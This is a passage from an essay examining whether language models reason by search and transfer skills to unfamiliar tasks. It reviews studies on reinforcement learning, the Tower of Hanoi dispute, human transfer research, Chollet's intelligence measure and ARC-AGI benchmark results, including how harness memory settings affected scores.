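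Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as search. A reasoner starts from the concepts in the question and moves through intermediate ones until it connects them to an answer. For this to count as search rather than a long calculation, both the choice of each step and the decision to stop must depend on the results so far. A procedure that always takes five steps in a fixed order would not qualify. They trace the idea to John Locke, who described the mind as bringing in intermediate ideas when it can't compare two ideas directly.

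They separate reasoning from memorisation, which is near-exact recall of a text, and from what they call comprehension. One of their examples of comprehension is a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. A system can pick the right answer by associating "people" with "populated areas", without a chain of steps. Comprehension in this sense is much weaker than understanding, which requires a model of the subject, so a system could pass every test of it and understand very little.

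Whether a question requires search also depends on who is answering. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school word problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to search for a solution to the next one, while the second may solve it by something like muscle memory. A correct answer looks the same in both cases, so they want evaluators to examine the written steps as well. Examining them helps only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, which they think evaluators have to establish.

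### Does training find new solutions or make old ones likelier?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one or runs the model's code through tests. Training then makes the successful solutions more probable. Like AlphaGo Zero's training, this stores the results of a search in the network.

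Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned how far the comparison goes. They compared base models with versions that had received this training. They gave each model a set number of attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

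A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises the rate to 80% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 40% and the base model 2%. Given 256 attempts, the base model has a better than 99% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶), so it will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only one. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern during a training run, in which success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

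The base models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the working on the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning in at least one attempt on 24 of 25 school word problems that a base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each. They also found that, on two competition problems, the base model already gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the small model could solve.

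"Already in the base model" is a matter of degree, however. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would hit on any solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they kept to practical numbers, such as 128 or 1,024. Someone who needs an answer on the first attempt gains a real ability when the success rate goes from 1% to 50%. Good steering produces exactly this kind of gain, so it is consistent with the reductive account. The worry for a forecaster is that training may be unable to reach solutions so improbable that no practical amount of sampling would produce them. The experiments suggest that it couldn't, for base models of up to 32 billion parameters and training runs of early 2025. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change this.

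Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared two pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained to reason at length, and gave both models the same total number of tokens for repeated attempts. On an older mathematics test, the two models in each pair scored about the same, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The reasoning models did better on a newer mathematics competition and on puzzles of medium difficulty. They may have abilities that show only on harder problems, though Shojaee and colleagues note that leaked test problems could explain the difference between the mathematics tests.

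*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, an ordered progression of problems. Order might matter because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn from. Practice on easier, related problems might raise its success rate from practically zero to a level where sampling can find a solution.

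### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple became much better known for testing models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder gradually and because the puzzles were less likely to have leaked into training text. They let models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write up to about 64,000 tokens and checked every move with a simulator. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, while reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Both kinds of model failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size.

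The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers included the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems of this kind.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so a long solution may exceed the output limit, and some models' outputs included a statement that the list was being cut short. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Lawsen pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds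 three people. When he asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, and maintained that their conclusions held. They were right that the models had enough space to write out their answers. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit. The models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. On River Crossing, most of them failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

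Accumulated small errors better explain the failures on the tower. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, the 255 moves for eight disks in 8%, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks in about 0.003%. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk tower, with the disks relabelled at random so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in the pattern that accumulating small random errors would produce.

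Shojaee and colleagues had argued against one version of this explanation. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. That rules out the random choice of tokens as the cause, but a system without randomness can still make mistakes. A constant error rate can't fully explain the collapse either. A model that usually goes wrong around the 40th of 255 moves has an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move, and at that rate it would finish a five-disk tower less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly, so the error rate per move must rise as the puzzle grows.

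In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to avoid long outputs, but the model still broke down at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four and had little trouble with a boat for two. It struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

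Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then completed a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system used a separate call to a language model for every move. It repeated each call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, then the vote is right with probability

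1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99, the system would solve the whole tower about a third of the time if it required a lead of three votes, and about 99% of the time if it required a lead of four. This assumes that the calls make their mistakes independently, and the system discards suspicious-looking answers partly to make that assumption hold. Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

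None of the Tower of Hanoi results is much evidence about search, because the puzzle has a well-known method. The solver moves everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then puts the rest back on top of it, using the same method for the smaller stack each time. Someone who knows this method never has to choose between alternatives. The models failed mostly because they carried out a known method inaccurately, which is why including the method in the prompt didn't help. Lawsen's programs are no better evidence of search, since the training text probably includes many programs for this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that someone has already divided the task into steps.

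River Crossing requires search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on it was consistent with searching. The model had trouble when few paths led to the goal, not simply when the path was long.

Later models still reach a limit on such puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to measure out water by pouring it between jugs. All of them solved the first three levels, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth, and none solved the fifth. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of logic puzzle, with five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels. On at least nine kinds, GPT-5 solved none of the five hardest puzzles, although on many of those kinds it solved most or all of the easier ones. On several kinds it also wrote much less at the hardest level than one level below, as Shojaee and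 colleagues had seen in older models, but on others it wrote more. The samples are small, and some results are odd. For example, GPT-5 failed all five easy Sudoku-like puzzles but solved all five at the next level. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so its results can't settle how far the best current models get.

### A program search without a neural network

Language models combine search with an enormous memory, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), instead built AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network. They tried it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule,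 so storing the rules from old puzzles is not enough.

AlexNot looks for a short program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It varies its candidate programs, keeps the ones that describe the examples most compactly, and varies those again, much as evolution does. This applies the preference for short programs in Legg and Hutter's formula, but at a reduced scale a computer can handle.

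AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger consider this comparable to the best three results of the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison favors AlexNot, because the contest used hidden puzzles and the public ones are open to anyone. On the contest's leaderboard, AlexNot combined with the previous year's winning neural network scored 31.53%. Case and Danger report that the combination beat either system alone.

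AlexNot shows that search can solve some new problems without a large store of learned material, but only with guidance. Case and Danger wrote pattern-matchers that direct the search towards ideas such as movement, counting and sameness, which nearly all people have and which the puzzles draw on by design. They therefore supplied the judgment that AlphaGo Zero had to learn. Sutton's lesson is that this approach works well at first but loses in the long run, and a score of 13% on puzzles that most people can solve doesn't refute him. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as evidence that explicit search is useful alongside neural networks, not that it should replace them.

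### Where search fails

AlphaGo Zero, AlexNot and the reasoning models all had a reliable goal test, at least during training. Many problems lack one. Suppose one candidate answer in 100,000 is right, and the test wrongly accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. For every right answer that passes, about 100 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer has about a 1% chance of being right. Searching ten times longer produces ten times as many accepted answers, each with the same 1% chance, so past this point only a better test helps.

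*SARL* (2026) describes the resulting bottleneck in training. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer, and it runs into difficulty in fields where the truth is ambiguous. Voting can sometimes replace a test, as it did on the 20-disk tower. But Meyerson and colleagues require that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. On a hard problem, the most common answer may well be wrong, and voting then makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

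Search also fails when the solver doesn't know which moves are useful. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards become especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the model makes eight attempts per problem, as in some experiments by Yue and colleagues, more than 99.9% of problems yield no reward. The model then has almost nothing to learn from, even if the test that checks its answers is perfect.

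Sometimes the step that solves a problem is not among the options being searched. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a plain 8 × 8 grid, and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes. A solver that searches through arrangements of dominoes will fail repeatedly without finding the reason, which becomes clear once the squares are coloured like a chessboard. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Searching through domino placements will never lead to this colouring, however much compute is used, because colouring the squares is not a way of placing a domino.

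A defender of the reductive account can answer that the solver should search for a better way to describe the problem, as Simon and Craig Kaplan argued in a 1990 study of the same puzzle. The answer is reasonable, but there are far more possible descriptions than arrangements, and the solver has no list of moves for searching through them. People who think of colouring the squares have usually seen another problem that could be solved by counting two kinds of thing, so they rely on skill transfer to decide where to search.

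## Skill transfer: learning unfamiliar tasks from few examples

A person who solves the domino puzzle by counting colours has carried a method over from some other problem. Psychologists call this near transfer if the old and new tasks are much alike, and far transfer if they have little in common. If knowing hollandaise helps a cook learn béarnaise, another sauce of butter and egg yolk, that is near transfer. If her years of cooking also helped her learn chess faster, that would be far transfer. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places, but the reductive account needs a good deal of far transfer, because search alone is too slow on a task unlike anything the solver has practised.

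### How little practice transfers in people

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and larger sizes. The trainees improved much more on the rectangles they had practised than on the rest. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improving one mental function rarely improves another by as much, however similar the two look. To explain this, Thorndike proposed that practice carries over only as far as two tasks share "identical elements", such as the same facts or steps.

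A century later, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the capacity to keep a few things in mind while using them. Their 2017 meta-analysis of working-memory training in children found a gain of about 0.46 standard deviations on similar memory tasks, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. The gain on less similar abilities, such as mathematics, was about 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move the same child to the 55th.

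Even that small gain may come mostly from the extra attention. In many of the studies, the comparison group carried on as usual. In studies where it did another new activity instead, far transfer nearly vanished. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined the existing meta-analyses and found that far transfer averaged zero after they corrected for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

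Most of these programmes were short and narrow, whereas school lasts for years and covers many subjects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from studies of more than 600,000 people, that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. This is consistent with Thorndike's view, since years of lessons teach many facts and habits that also help on an IQ test.

People also fail to notice when a method they already know applies to a new problem. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten found it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who splits his army and sends it to a fortress by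 several roads, and about three in ten of them found the answer. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters did.

All this fits Branwen's picture of the mind as a collection of special cases, but it doesn't explain how people cope with new situations every day. Perhaps their experience is so broad that they can nearly always draw on something similar. Or they may rely on an ability to learn that hardly changes with practice at particular tasks, in which case studying skill transfer would reveal little about it.

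### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, behind them all. Later studies have found the same correlations, and in a typical set of mental tests a single factor accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences between people. Patel noticed the same pattern informally in his clever friends.

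Language models show an even stronger pattern. David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), analysed the scores of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. This seems to support the view that training in one subject improves performance in all of them.

But correlated scores don't prove transfer. If one developer has ten times another's budget and buys ten times as many mathematics and legal texts, its model will do better in both subjects, even if learning mathematics didn't help it with law. Leaderboards also contain many close variants of the same few models, and these variants are likely to be good or bad at the same things.

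A general factor also does not require a general ability. Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916 with a model similar to the following. Each mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities, each strong or weak by chance, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5. A statistician would find a strong general factor in a population of such minds, even though none of them has a general ability.

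To show transfer, a researcher has to train a system on one thing, keep everything else the same, and see whether it improves at another. The work on procedural training data did this for language models, which then improved at specific algorithmic skills.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* questions whether tests of intelligence should measure skill. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) summarises his argument as a contrast between two traditions. One, which Chollet associates with Darwin and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, treats intelligence as a collection of task-specific skills, while the other, which he associates with Turing and John McCarthy, treats it as the ability to acquire new skills. Chollet sides with the second because he sees skills as the product of intelligence.

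His formula expresses this as a ratio. For a single task it is roughly

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

All three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the part of that program that a learner would still lack if it had only what it started with and the shortest program that succeeds on the practice material. A high value means the real task differs a lot from the practice. Priors are the part the learner has before it begins. Experience is the relevant new information that the practice provides. Chollet counts it at every exposure, so information that a learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. The full formula averages the ratio over possible courses of practice and over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on tasks that matter more.

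Suppose two players are learning a card game whose shortest winning strategy is 1,000 bits long. Each starts with 200 relevant bits, so their priors are 0.2. They practise on the same hands, and the simplest strategy that wins all those hands would still leave them 400 bits short of the winning strategy, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. The first player learns the missing 800 bits in one pass, so her experience is 0.8 and her score is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. The second learns only 200 bits per pass, so he meets 800 new bits on the first pass, then 600, 400 and 200, for a total of 2,000. His experience is 2.0 and his score is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 2.0), or about 0.18. They end up playing equally well, but by this measure the first player is more than twice as intelligent. A computer programmed with the whole strategy would play as well as they do but score zero, because it would have nothing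 left to generalise.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system because, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, that would require finding the shortest program, which is impossible. The choice of tasks is also disputable, and Pfister and Jud note that Chollet accepts there may be many valid ways to measure intelligence. The formula is still useful because it shows that a test score leaves out the ratio, which could have almost any value for a system that scores high at the end of training.

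Patel asked why the difference matters if developers can train a model on everything, since nothing would then be unfamiliar to it and it could do whatever people do. Chollet answered that the world keeps changing, so no one can train a model in advance on everything that will come up. He compared intelligence to finding a path across a map that is partly covered by fog. Someone with a complete and permanent map could memorise every route and would need no intelligence. Pfister and Jud similarly concede that skills and intelligence can replace each other wherever all the conditions are known.

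### Doing more with less, and adapting fast

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell proposed a related standard in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from how efficiently it does it, and treat intelligence as doing more with less. Long multiplication is more intelligent than a table of products in this sense, because a few lines of instructions replace billions of entries. Their standard can include time, energy and computation as well as the knowledge and practice in Chollet's ratio. A learner that needs only three examples but a warehouse of computers to study them does well on Chollet's ratio and badly on their standard.

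A third proposal, from Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, is that researchers should stop aiming at AGI and judge systems by how quickly they learn new tasks and how many they can learn. This criterion resembles Chollet's but treats prior knowledge differently. Chollet's ratio falls as a system's built-in knowledge rises. Goldfeder and colleagues think that fast adaptation requires strong assumptions about the world, and they recommend giving systems as much general knowledge as possible beforehand. A cook with thirty years' experience who masters a new dish in one evening would do very well by their measure, but her score on Chollet's would also depend on how much of the dish she already knew.

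Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people are good at what mattered for their survival and can't see what they are bad at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who plays far worse than a program that is not especially hard to write. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no algorithm beats all others on every possible problem.

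Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, and Elon Musk agreed with him. On their view, the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have so little of all three that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

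Hassabis is probably right about what a brain could do in principle, but the same is true of a patient clerk with unlimited paper, so it tells us little about intelligence. The appeal to all possible problems is also weak, because most of them have no pattern and no learner could do well on those. Pfister and Jud point out that intelligence applies only to worlds with some regularity, and that one algorithm can outperform another across all such worlds without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorem. Chess is the better argument, because it has plenty of regularity and people are still bad at it compared with computers.

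### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Along with his formula, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. He designed it to keep both priors and experience low, so that a high score requires generalisation. Its coloured-grid puzzles require only the knowledge small children have of objects, counting and simple geometry. They have the same format as the ones AlexNot tried, typically with three example pairs. The rule might be to mirror the picture or to recolour one kind of shape. The solver gets two attempts at the new grid and must get every cell right.

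*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Chollet told Patel that ordinary people scored about 85%, a figure that came from workers on an online platform. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2023 the record had risen only to 30%. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% by retraining its network on each puzzle's examples.

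In June of that year, Chollet told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. He said that models failed on the puzzles simply because the puzzles were unfamiliar, and that he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new. When Patel asked whether 80% on ARC would put language models on track for AGI, Chollet answered "quite possibly, yes", provided that the developers had not tried to anticipate the test in training, because a model trained on hundreds of millions of similar puzzles could do well by memory.

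Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on puzzles that ARC Prize had kept unpublished. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on part of the public practice set, so the result did not strictly meet his condition. But the practice puzzles exist to show solvers the format, and few people would consider it cheating to look at them.

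Chollet was wrong about how soon the score would come, but closer to right about what it would take. Patel had told him that supporters of scaling expected to add some form of adaptation at test time and thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet replied that such adaptation was "everything", and that adding it was not a technical detail. o3 did add test-time compute on a large scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that models without test-time compute still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But supporters of scaling were right that developers could add test-time adaptation quickly.

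Pfister and Jud argued that o3, which used an estimated $346,000 of computation, had succeeded by massive trial and error. Trial and error suits ARC-AGI-1 because a solver can check any candidate rule against the example pairs before it answers, and all the rules are combinations of a small set of operations. Most real problems offer neither advantage. A surgeon, for example, can't try a thousand procedures on a patient and keep the best. The need for a reliable goal test limits search in general, and because ARC-AGI-1 provides one, a high score may reflect good search more than efficient learning.

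### Could training on similar puzzles explain the scores?

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles require combining several rules, applying them in sequence, or treating shapes as symbols. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two ordinary people had solved. The top score in the 2025 contest was 24%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with additional software that made it check and revise its answers.

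By then Chollet and colleagues suspected that training had, in effect, given the models practice at ARC. Models receive ARC puzzles as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. When they tested a version of Gemini 3, its written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data had evidently included a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether Google had intended this, or how much it had helped.

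In the mechanism they have in mind, a developer can ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning rather than have it memorise answers. After millions of repetitions, almost any hidden puzzle closely resembles one the model has trained on. Solving it then requires near transfer instead of far transfer, so the model has little need to adapt.

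Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Another small network, from the 2025 contest, scored 45% and 8%. Practice on this kind of puzzle can clearly produce a high score on the easier version. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity, because the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also harder for people.

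However, the 2025 contest included CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters and no previous training. For each puzzle, it starts from random numbers and searches for the most compact description of the examples. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. Practice on similar puzzles can't explain that score, although its designers built useful assumptions about grids into the network.

### Games without instructions

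ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player should have learned from earlier ones, so success depends on transfer within the game.

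Each move counts towards the score, which removes the free trial and error that Pfister and Jud had criticised. The score for a level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

so a system that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The human number is roughly the median among testers who finished the level. Later levels count for more, and a level the system never finishes scores zero.

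To limit the benefit of practice, ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It made the hidden games harder and deliberately gave them different rules. The designers also checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

The statement that people can solve 100% of the games reflects how ARC Prize selected them. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished every level. An average player does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games.

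When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among language models, at 0.5%. A little later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines recordings of the two later models' play and finds that prior knowledge often hurt their performance. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves testing rules from those games. Psychologists call this negative transfer, where an old skill interferes with learning a new one.

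Success on one level could also mislead the models. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough to finish despite the error. On the second level, which required pushing pieces into matching shapes, the model kept relying on the teleport theory and never recovered. This differs from the failure of Gick and Holyoak's subjects, who had a good method and didn't apply it.

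### What the model is allowed to remember

In July 2026 OpenAI noticed that ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what the model sees, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The harness kept only a record of moves and any brief notes the model had written. Once that record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part too. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again from scratch on every turn.

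OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that developers had not made them for this test and that all customers could use them.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was then evaluated on both versions of the test. The scores in the table come from the launch results in *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and OpenAI.

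| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | hidden | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | hidden | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | keeps reasoning | public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | standard | hidden | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | standard | hidden | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | keeps reasoning | hidden | 99.9% |

As TNW pointed out, the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many news reports instead used Astra's 99.9%, which comes from a different test.

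A player could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human median, since (1 ÷ 1.26)² is about 0.63, or by matching people on most levels and getting stuck on the later ones. Failing only the last level of a five-level game lowers the score by a third. In either case, 62.7% on the hidden games is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the easier public ones.

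The harness made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" and a harness that kept its state, but only 62.7% with maximum reasoning and a harness that did not. With reasoning off, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at this setting probably came from keeping a better record of what had happened in the game.

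One odd result fits this explanation. With the standard harness, Astra did worse on "low" reasoning (17.5%) than on "none" (35.2%), perhaps because without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into the visible notes, which that harness carries forward. ARC Prize's figures aren't enough to tell whether the explanation is right, because its second harness changed two things at once and chance could account for some of the difference between settings.

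So a large part of the models' apparent inability to adapt came from their inability to remember. A person who forgot her plans after every move would also do badly at these games, even if she learned quickly. ARC Prize's human testers could remember their earlier moves, so the harness that preserves a model's reasoning between moves is the more natural comparison with people. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common basis for comparing models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

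Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help and reached only 38.3% on easier games, while Astra beat that score on harder games without the help. Something else improved between the two models. The memory here also lasts for only one game and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't fill the gap in long-term storage that Hendrycks and colleagues found.

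### How Astra compares with people

ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might learn to finish the games but would need far more exploration than people. In the run with maximum reasoning and a harness that kept Astra's reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median for each level includes only people who finished it, so this compares Astra with the more successful testers.

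The recordings show that Astra did this by inventing a compact notation for each game, which it used to record where things were, what the controls did and which steps came next. In a separate trial, it could also write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. In 2024 Chollet said that language models were very bad at building new programs from pieces of old ones. Astra's work on the maze looks like a clear case of a model doing this, although the human testers had no coding tools.

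These results look different under each of the three measures of intelligence. Astra does very well on speed of adaptation, at least when speed is measured in moves. It does worse on doing more with less. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

Chollet's ratio is the hardest to apply because it depends on how much relevant knowledge Astra had before the game, and counting actions measures only its experience during the game. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of invented games in the same style, its priors were high and its score is less impressive. The format has been public since a preview in July 2025, so any developer had time to do this. ARC Prize doesn't discuss the possibility in its report on Astra.

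Practice may not explain everything, because the hidden games differ from the public ones by design, and ARC Prize found that preparation for particular games carried over poorly. With a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game and stayed at 0% on another. However, training on a very large number of invented games would be broader preparation, and the precedent of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 is not encouraging.

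If Astra had become much better at learning in general, we might expect it to have improved on other tasks too. TNW reported that it scored no higher than its predecessor on a broad index of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, and did worse on some kinds of work. This is only weak evidence of narrow training, because most such tests measure existing skill, and Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the next day.

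The news site EconoTimes was still reporting the September scores on 28 October 2026. OpenAI has since released newer models. In the weekly newsletter issue *AI #197*, Zvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

Chollet's conditions of 2024 are now close to being met. Astra has adapted on the spot to dozens of games that its developers had not seen, though it is unclear how closely its training resembled them. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the world often has neither. Chollet proposed a different test in December 2024, writing that we will know AGI has arrived when we can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now working on its next set of tasks and is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of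 AI systems that improve themselves.

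## The argument that retrieving an answer is not understanding it

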